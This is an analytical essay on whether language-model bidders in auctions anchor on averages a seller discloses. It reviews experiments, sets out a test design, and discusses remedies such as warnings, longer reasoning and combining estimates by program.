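In a common-value auction, the bidder with the highest estimate of the item's value tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. Bidders who don't allow for this can pay more than the item is worth, which economists call the winner's curse.

In 1997, Avery and Kagel tested people in a simple version that *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) uses as an example. Two bidders each saw a different number between 1 and 4, and the item was worth the sum of the two. Someone who saw 1.5 might reason that the other number is 2.5 on average and bid 4. But if both bidders reason this way, she wins only when the other number is below 1.5. That number then averages 1.25, so on average the item is worth 2.75 and she pays 3.75.

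A bidder who allows for this bids twice her own number, because her exact bid matters only when her rival's bid, and so her rival's number, is close to hers. Experienced bidders raised their bids by 1.34 for each extra point in their own number. The increase would be 1 under the naive rule and 2 under full correction, so they had corrected about a third of the way.

The auctioneer disclosed no reference value, but bidders could work out the average of 2.5. Relying on it was a mistake because winning meant that the other number was probably lower. In Yin's auction, winning gave a pooled bidder no information about its own valuation, so the average remained the right estimate.

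Shah and colleagues ran common-value auctions with language models. The program drew the true value from 20 to 29 and added noise between −20 and 20 to produce each bidder's reading. The prompt explained this procedure but contained no average or other reference value. The table shows how much winning GPT-4o bidders gained or lost on average.

| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
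|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | −2.83 |

People also lose more when there are more bidders and suffer a stronger winner's curse under first-price rules. GPT-5-mini also made substantial errors in common-value auctions, although it bid almost perfectly when it knew its valuation.

The noise was so large that most readings gave a bidder no information about the true value. If a bidder's reading is 35, the true value could be anything from 20 (with noise of 15) to 29 (with noise of 6), all equally likely. The best estimate is therefore 24.5, the middle of the range, the same as before the reading. This is true of every reading from 9 to 40, and more than three quarters of readings fall in that range. A sensible bidder would have offered about 24.5, or slightly less, for almost any reading.

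GPT-4o's bids seem to have followed the readings much more closely than that. In the second-price auctions, the price was 1.30 below the true value with four bidders and 2.83 above it with seven, a rise of 4.1. The second-highest reading is on average 4 above the true value with four bidders and 10 above it with seven, a rise of 6. These rises are consistent with GPT-4o bidding about 0.7 more for each extra point in its reading. The estimate is rough because it assumes that GPT-4o used the same bidding rule at both sizes and that random variation in its bids had little effect on the price.

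On this evidence, GPT-4o gave its own reading too much weight and the middle of the range too little, which looks like the opposite of anchoring on a group average. But the prompt stated the reading as a number and left the bidder to calculate the midpoint. A model that gives extra weight to whichever number the prompt supplies would bid closer to its reading here and closer to the tier average in Yin's auction.

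*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports similar errors. ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid against simulated agents that stood in for people. At high valuations, the models bid less than their readings suggested but still enough to suffer the winner's curse. At low valuations, they hardly allowed for the chance that a reading was too low. Feedback on earlier auctions reduced the curse. The abstract does not mention a disclosed average.

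High readings tend to be too high and low ones too low, so a good estimate lies closer to the middle than the reading does. Models that correct too little in both directions are relying too heavily on their own readings. The experiment does not show what they would do if the seller also announced the average.

Models don't always rely on their own recognition of an item, though. In the art auctions of *Do Language Models Deceive?*, they recognised masterpieces but assigned them minimal value when the listing had no ownership history. That may have been sensible, since a famous picture without that history could be a copy.

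### When the wording changes the bid

Zhu and colleagues gave bidders their exact valuations and disclosed no reference value, so their experiment can't show anchoring on an average. The results show how easily bids can change for other reasons. Across four models, bids in the second-price auction differed from valuations by an average of $3.20. A prompt that explained what happens to winners and losers reduced the gap to $1.29. Asking bidders to think about what their rivals would do increased the average gap from $3.16 to $3.93.

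GPT-4o also seems to bid too low out of habit. It bid 88% of its valuation under second-price rules and 82% under first-price rules, although bidding the full valuation is best only under second-price rules. If it discounted an estimate of 0.79 the same way, it would bid about 0.70 in a second-price auction, and an observer who saw only the bid could mistake this for anchoring on a lower number.

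Zhu and colleagues classify some of the bidders' plans as "salient-number anchoring". For example, a Gemini bidder with a valuation of $17 started from half its value and bid $8.50. Nobody had suggested $8.50, so the label describes an arbitrary rule of thumb, not the influence of a disclosed number.

Newer models usually bid their exact valuations, but wording can mislead them too. When the prompt described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, the model correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, but this was a second-price auction. A test for anchoring therefore has to keep the explanation of the rules identical in every condition and ask for the estimate as well as the bid.

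### A reading and an average

The missing test would give each bidder the tier average and a noisy reading of its own valuation. Suppose the valuations in a tier follow a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.10. Reading errors also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and one bidder's reading is 0.90.

The bidder's valuation could be 0.90, but valuations that high are uncommon in this tier. It is more likely that the valuation is somewhat lower and the reading came out too high. The earlier formula for combining two estimates applies here too. If *s* is the spread of valuations around the average and *e* is the typical error of the reading, the average deserves this weight:

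*w* = *e*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

This weight minimises the average squared error, which is *w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*e*².

Both *s* and *e* are 0.10 here, so the average should get a weight of 0.5, and the correct estimate is 0.80. Its typical error is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for either number alone. When the distributions are bell curves, no other way of combining the two numbers gives a smaller typical error.

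A bidder that copies the average would answer 0.70. One that anchors on the average without copying it would answer between 0.70 and 0.80. One that discounts it, as people often do with advice, would answer between 0.80 and 0.90.

An answer of 0.80 would not prove that the bidder inferred correctly, because a bidder that always splits the difference between two numbers would also give it. The test therefore has to vary the error in the reading. The table shows what different bidders would estimate from the same average and reading. The last column replaces the average with a random number and assumes that a bidder with only a reading would use that reading as its estimate.

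| Bidder | Error 0.05 | Error 0.10 | Error 0.20 | Random 0.70, error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers correctly | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Copies any number from the seller | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Copies averages only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Always splits the difference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The anchoring bidder in the table works out the correct estimate and then moves it halfway towards the seller's number. Real anchoring could be stronger or weaker, but the estimates would still respond to the error in the reading and be too close to the average each time, and a random number would move them too.

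Rounds with accurate readings best distinguish copying from correct inference. The two differ by 0.16 when the error is 0.05, but by only 0.04 when it is 0.20. As the error grows further, the correct weight on the average approaches 1 and the difference disappears. Yin's bidders had no reading at all, the extreme case, so we cannot tell from their bids which explanation is correct.

### The controls

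The random number tests whether the bidder follows numbers that should not affect its bid. The test should also present the same figure as the average from an unrelated auction. That average is just as irrelevant, but it sounds more official, and the same auctioneer gives it in nearly the same words. A bidder that ignores the random number but follows the unrelated average is probably responding to how the number is presented, without checking what it describes. Jhang found that newer models ignore random numbers and follow reliable sources, but on factual questions that the models could often answer without help.

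Each reading should appear with both a high and a low average, because a cautious bidder can otherwise look anchored. Suppose the reading is 0.70, both errors are 0.10, and the bidder infers correctly but always subtracts 0.05 to be safe. It answers 0.60 when the average is 0.60, as if it had copied the average, and 0.70 when the average is 0.80, as if it had ignored it. The answers differ by 0.10 and the averages by 0.20, so the anchoring index is 0.5, which is the correct weight for the average. If the number shown were random, the index should be 0.

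It is better to generate many tiers and pick out bidders that happened to get the same reading but different averages than to invent the high and low averages. An invented average would carry no information, so the correct weight on it would be 0. Bidders see both the reading and the average, so choosing rounds by those numbers does not change what the bidders should infer from them.

Another version would disclose the average valuation of the other bidders only. Suppose a tier has four members, and the prompt states that the program draws each valuation independently from a bell curve centred on 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A bidder's reading is 0.90, again with an error of 0.10, and the disclosed average is 0.65. If the average covers only the other three, it is irrelevant to this bidder's valuation, and the correct estimate stays at 0.80. If it includes the bidder, the correct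 estimate falls to about 0.76. A model that gives the same estimate in both cases has failed to account for whether the average includes its own valuation, although that could be a reasoning error rather than anchoring.

Recording an estimate before and after disclosure directly measures the weight a model gives the average, but asking twice can change the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to an earlier answer more when they can see it, while in the T-shirt experiment a follow-up question could make a model abandon its price. The researcher should also get the two estimates in separate conversations. A model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so unlike a person who has seen the average, it can serve as its own control group.

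If the other tier members have readings of their own, their bids also contain information about this bidder's valuation. The tier's total is fixed, so low bids from the others suggest that their valuations are low and this bidder's is higher. Winning would then be evidence of a higher valuation, and the correct bid would no longer equal the estimate. A program can avoid this by drawing the price at random, as in the experiment where students priced keyboards and wine.

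The test should use many different readings and averages, because repeating one prompt adds little. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), GPT-4o and two Claude models acted as sellers and set minimum prices over 60 rounds. Prices from a repeat of the experiment correlated with the original prices at more than 0.99, and changing the temperature made little difference.

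A capable model may recognise the problem as a textbook exercise and apply the formula. That would show that it can infer correctly, but not that it does so when it isn't told the size of the errors. A second version could replace the error figures with 20 earlier readings, each paired with the true valuation, so that the bidder has to estimate how reliable a reading is.

### Why a first-price auction would not settle it

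Yin proposes extending the experiment to first-price auctions. This would be useful for studying advertising, but the bids would depend mostly on what the bidder expects its rivals to do.

As in the example of the Berlin students, a bidder that expects higher rival bids may do best to raise its own, even though its valuation has not changed. A disclosed average can create that expectation by showing that rivals value the item more than the bidder thought. The bidder then raises its bid, as it might if it had anchored on the average, but it has made no mistake. In a second-price auction, any change would be an error for a bidder that knows its valuation.

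Copying the tier average is also harder to recognise under first-price rules. With ten bidders and uniform valuations, the standard formula is to bid nine tenths of one's valuation, so a pooled bidder with an expected value of 0.79 might bid 0.71. But if it takes into account that the others in its tier have the same expected value, it has to bid close to 0.79 to beat them. A bid of 0.79 could therefore come from copying the average or from unusually careful reasoning about rivals.

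The researcher could take that reasoning out of the task by telling bidders how likely each bid is to win. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) did this with six small reasoning models. Each model received its exact valuation and a list of five or seven possible bids with their chances of winning, but no reference value. It only had to multiply each bid's chance of winning by the profit it would bring and choose the bid with the highest result.

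Even then, their wrong answers tended to be the highest bid listed, wherever it appeared in the list. Models sometimes chose it after correctly calculating that another bid was better. They may have been biased towards the highest number or may have given too much weight to winning, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Much of the loss arose because Khaleti and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short. When five of the models could reason for longer and stop on their own, they recovered 91% to 100% of the profit that perfect calculation would have added to the bids they made without reasoning.

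## Relying on supplied numbers: risks and remedies

In Yin's auction, GPT-4o would have bid much the same whether it inferred its valuation from the average, anchored on it or copied it, because the average was always true and always described the bidder's own tier. The difference between these explanations matters when a supplied number can be false or irrelevant.

### When the seller overstates the average

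Suppose the true tier average is 0.70, but the seller announces 0.80. Every bidder in the tier copies the figure and bids 0.80. The winner pays 0.80 for an item worth 0.70 to it on average, so its expected loss is 0.10. If the seller had announced the true average, the price would have been 0.70, so the seller gains the same 0.10.

An accurate number can cause the same overpayment if it describes something other than the current tier. If last month's tier averaged 0.80 and today's averages 0.70, a group of bidders that copies last month's figure overpays by the same 0.10.

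As before, a bidder that makes this mistake alone loses nothing on average, because it pays the second-highest bid. Bidders start to lose when a second one copies the number too. A careful bidder that offers 0.70 avoids the loss itself but cannot keep the others from losing.

A seller that announced 0.60 would lower its own revenue. Bidders should therefore expect a dishonest seller's errors to run upwards.

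### Honest and unverified disclosure

Yin compares the results with auction theory that assumes the seller commits to a disclosure rule in advance. Such a seller can choose how much to reveal, but any average it discloses is correct, so a bidder with no other information should give it full weight.

A seller that is free to misreport will announce a higher average whenever bidders would believe it. If the seller would announce 0.80 whatever the true average, the announcement contains no information, and bidders should use the estimate they would have made without it.

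Most cases lie in between. Suppose a bidder thinks the tier average is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.80. It also thinks that half of all sellers are honest and the other half always announce 0.80. In 100 auctions, it would expect 25 honest announcements of 0.70 and 25 honest announcements of 0.80. The 50 dishonest sellers would all announce 0.80, and half of them would happen to be right. So 50 of the 75 announcements of 0.80 are true, and the bidder's estimate after hearing one should be:

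(50 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.70) ÷ 75 = 0.767

If 90% of sellers were honest, the estimate would rise to 0.791. A bidder can fully believe an announcement of 0.70 in either case, because only honest sellers make it. A careful bidder therefore discounts high announcements but not low ones, instead of subtracting the same amount from every figure.

A buyer that later finds out what its purchases were worth can also check whether the seller's averages were accurate. In a tier that runs from 0.4 to 1, valuations have a standard deviation of about 0.17. After 12 purchases, the buyer's average valuation has a standard error of about 0.05, so an overstatement of 0.10 would begin to be detectable. Advertisers would need many more purchases, because a single impression usually leads to no sale. Yin's bidders could not do this check, since each round was independent and they learned nothing from earlier ones.

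Models may give extra weight to an official source even when they should be suspicious of it. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it almost always answered correctly, and added a note naming a wrong answer. The error rate was 10 to 27 percentage points higher when the note came from the session's organiser or a professor than when it came from another participant. Assertive wording had a similar effect. When the note also contained a persuasive false argument and came before the question, the error rate rose from 1% to 67%.

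An auctioneer has much the same standing as the organiser and also has a financial reason to mislead. Ni tested only one model, and models differ widely in how readily they defer.

### The same mistake at the same time

A false average does the most harm when several bidders copy it in the same auction. Suppose two bidders in the same tier each copy a false average in 10% of auctions. Both would copy it in only 1% of auctions if they did so independently, but bidders that run on the same model and receive the same message may copy it in the same auctions. The winner would then overpay in up to 10% of auctions. All of Yin's bidders ran on the same model, GPT-4o, at temperature 0.

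Consulting more agents does not correct an error they all share. If ten agents make independent errors of about 0.10, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 0.03, but if all ten copy a number that is wrong by 0.10, the average is wrong by 0.10 too.

Using different models may not solve the problem. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) found that models from different companies can repeat the same false number. Yang asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English, each containing three to seven errors. Some prompts gave no number, while others gave the true number of errors, two more or two fewer.

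The table shows how far, on average, the models' counts were from the truth. The anchoring index compares the prompts that overstated the number with those that understated it.

| Model | No number in the prompt | Prompt overstates by 2 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.0 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +2.0 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +2.0 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +1.9 | 0.88 |
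| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.4 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.9 | 0.04 |

The four GPT and Claude models made quite different errors when given no number, but almost exactly the same error when given the same false number. The Gemini models barely reacted to the number, but they also reported too few errors under every prompt, so a general tendency to underreport may explain their weak reaction.

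GPT-4o repeated the overstated count for all 123 passages. In one passage, it found one error when given no count. When given a count of six, it listed six errors, including several spacing errors that did not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in another passage when given no count, but only two when given a count of two.

These models could have checked the claim against the text in front of them, but Yin's bidders could not check the tier average, so GPT-4o would probably have adopted a false average as readily as a true one. The comparison is imperfect because a prompt to find all of the "exactly" six errors is partly an instruction to produce six, and Yang does not separate anchoring from obedience to the prompt.

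Yang also shows how supplying a correct number can make a model look better than it is. In a second test with 83 passages, stating the true number of errors raised the models' average score for counting them by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for correcting them by only 0.04. The models got the total right largely because the prompt supplied it, and they had become little better at finding the errors.

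### Poor stand-ins for people

People and language models can give the same answer for different reasons, so a model that matches human behaviour in one experiment may not be the proxy for people that Yin hopes for.

Suppose people estimate their valuation at 0.70 and give an announced average half the weight, while a model copies the average. If the seller honestly announces 0.70, both bid 0.70, and the model looks like a perfect substitute for human bidders. If the seller falsely announces 0.80, people bid 0.75 and the model bids 0.80. A regulator that used the model to study dishonest sellers would conclude that buyers lose 0.10 on average, twice the true figure of 0.05.

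Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models with people on 62 questions from the online prediction experiment described earlier, which Yasseri and Reher published as *Fooled by facts*. GPT-4's average anchoring index was 0.45, against 0.61 for people. These averages are fairly close, but the models' answers varied much less than people's. Lou and Sun asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question 30 times. In 78 of 108 sets of answers to questions with a relevant background figure and no further hint, the model gave practically the same number every time. This matters for bidding because an auction's price depends on how much the bidders disagree.

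A model can also resemble people in one bias and differ in another. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on management decisions with and without a feature known to bias people. Anchors moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's, by an average of 16% of the answer scale. Describing the same options as gains or losses (framing) moved the answers by 34% of the scale in the opposite direction from people's. Each result rests on only five decisions, but all seven models showed both patterns. A researcher who checked only for anchoring would have overestimated how well these models can stand in for people.

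Yin simulated both the advertisers and their valuations, so the experiment does not directly show how agents buying advertising for real companies treat a disclosed average. Direct evidence would require records of what the seller disclosed, what the agent bid and what the impression was worth.

### Telling the model to ignore the number

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Lou and Sun tested it along with three other prompts on 12 questions in which the hint was another player's prediction. The table shows anchoring indices calculated from the published average answers.

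| Remedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the hint | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the prompts made a useful difference. Following another player's prediction can be sensible, but not after an instruction to ignore it. The wording may have undermined the instruction by describing the prediction as an expert's.

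Giving GPT-4 two opposing predictions worked better on some questions. One prompt about the temperature in Ottawa included the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and GPT-4 answered 68 when given no predictions. When it reasoned step by step with one player's prediction, it answered about 61 if the prediction was 60 and about 76 if it was 76. With both predictions, it answered 68.5. Its answer without predictions also followed a supplied number, although last week's temperature is a reasonable guide to this week's.

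The remedy worked on the eight questions where the two predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's original answer, but failed on the other four. In one of those four, GPT-4 originally answered 234,700, but both predictions pulled its answer upwards, to about 453,500 when it saw them together. Choosing predictions that balance each other therefore requires some idea of the right answer, so a bidder that has only the seller's figure cannot choose another to offset it.

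Later work found that warnings sometimes help. In an experiment on financial advice, Bakshi and colleagues gave models a warning that explained how unreliable the number was, and it worked on most of them. Such an explanation may be more useful than a bare instruction to ignore the number.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had mixed results when they warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier judgements. On 219 business messages that another model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt included a false earlier label. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the false label. But a similar warning had not reduced the overall drop in GPT-4.1's grades for a summary.

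Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of questions that they counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supply background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Let the model revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Train it on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
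| Have it set a standard before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

With about 100 questions per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The largest improvement, 10 points for Llama, came entirely from the two-step questions. On the slot-machine questions, where the number was plainly irrelevant, the same remedy raised the share from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. Huang and colleagues also tried a method that compares the model's early and final layers as it generates each word, which changed the overall shares by less than four points.

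Asking for several estimates at once is no more dependable, as Jhang found.

### More reasoning

If anchoring comes from a hasty first answer, a model that reasons for longer should anchor less. The two reasoning models Huang and colleagues tested did anchor least, but they also differed from the others in size and training.

Kraishan's comparison is cleaner because it pairs reasoning models with close relatives that answer directly, or runs the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any of the four model families. Kraishan also measured how much each model wrote before answering, because the limits set in the request did not always control it. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) at each of three very different limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more as its limit rose, from nothing to about 620 tokens on average, but its overall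 bias did not fall. Anchoring, tested separately, did not reliably decline with longer reasoning either. Reasoning at much greater length could still help, since these amounts are modest.

Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five decisions, but only by about a tenth on average, and the reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

Step-by-step reasoning can also increase the influence of an irrelevant number. When Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion separately before grading the summary, the drop in its grades grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The anchoring index within that condition rose from 0.27 to 0.51.

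### Writing down an estimate first

A bidder could record its own estimate before it learns the average. This might make it less likely to abandon a good estimate, since the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested changed their initial answers less often when those answers were visible to them.

Showing a model its earlier answer does not make it weigh advice correctly, though. Gemma 3 12B still moved its confidence about twice as far as it should have after opposing advice. When it received no advice, seeing its earlier answer made it overconfident by 21 percentage points.

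Ni's experiment shows a drawback of this remedy. When Qwen3.5-27B was given a correct worked answer before a wrong note, it was much less likely to abandon that answer, even if the prompt attributed the answer to someone else. But a wrong worked answer was just as hard to displace. A note naming the correct option fixed 80% of the model's mistakes without the wrong worked answer and 23% with it.

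Models can sometimes correct a wrong earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then showed it the wrong choice as its own, and it changed that choice 75% of the time. Gemma could easily check this answer, whereas a bidder has no such check on its valuation.

In Yin's auction, recording an estimate could have made the bids worse. Suppose the bidders in the high tier write down 0.75 and then learn that the true average is 0.661. They should drop their first estimate completely. If they instead bid halfway between the two figures, at about 0.71, the winner overpays by more than 0.04 on average.

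A model may also abandon a recorded estimate when challenged. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave up its T-shirt price after one follow-up question. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models "Are you sure?" after they had answered reasoning and mathematics questions. Some abandoned correct answers while others kept theirs, and their initial accuracy did not explain the difference. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), whether a challenged model gives in or corrects itself also depends on how long its reply can be.

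### Keeping the number out of the prompt

The most direct remedy for an irrelevant number is to leave it out. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend this for earlier scores, and Yang recommends it for expected error counts. If a number has to stay, Yang suggests monitoring how often the model's answer repeats it exactly.

Leaving out the tier average would protect bidders from a dishonest seller but also deprive them of the best information an honest seller can give. It is safer to ask the model for its estimate in a conversation that never mentions the average, and have an ordinary program combine the two figures. The program can weight the seller's average according to how accurate the seller's past figures have been.

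Suppose the model estimates 0.75 and the seller announces 0.80. Past purchases show that this seller overstates the average by 0.10, so the program corrects the announcement to 0.70. If the corrected figures are typically off by 0.05 and the model's estimates by 0.15, and the errors are independent, the weight on the seller's figure should be:

0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.9

The program therefore bids 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.705. If every bidder did this, the winner would still overpay, but by 0.005 instead of 0.10. The method depends on a record of past purchases, so the program could still be misled by a new seller, or by one that builds up a good record and then starts exaggerating more.
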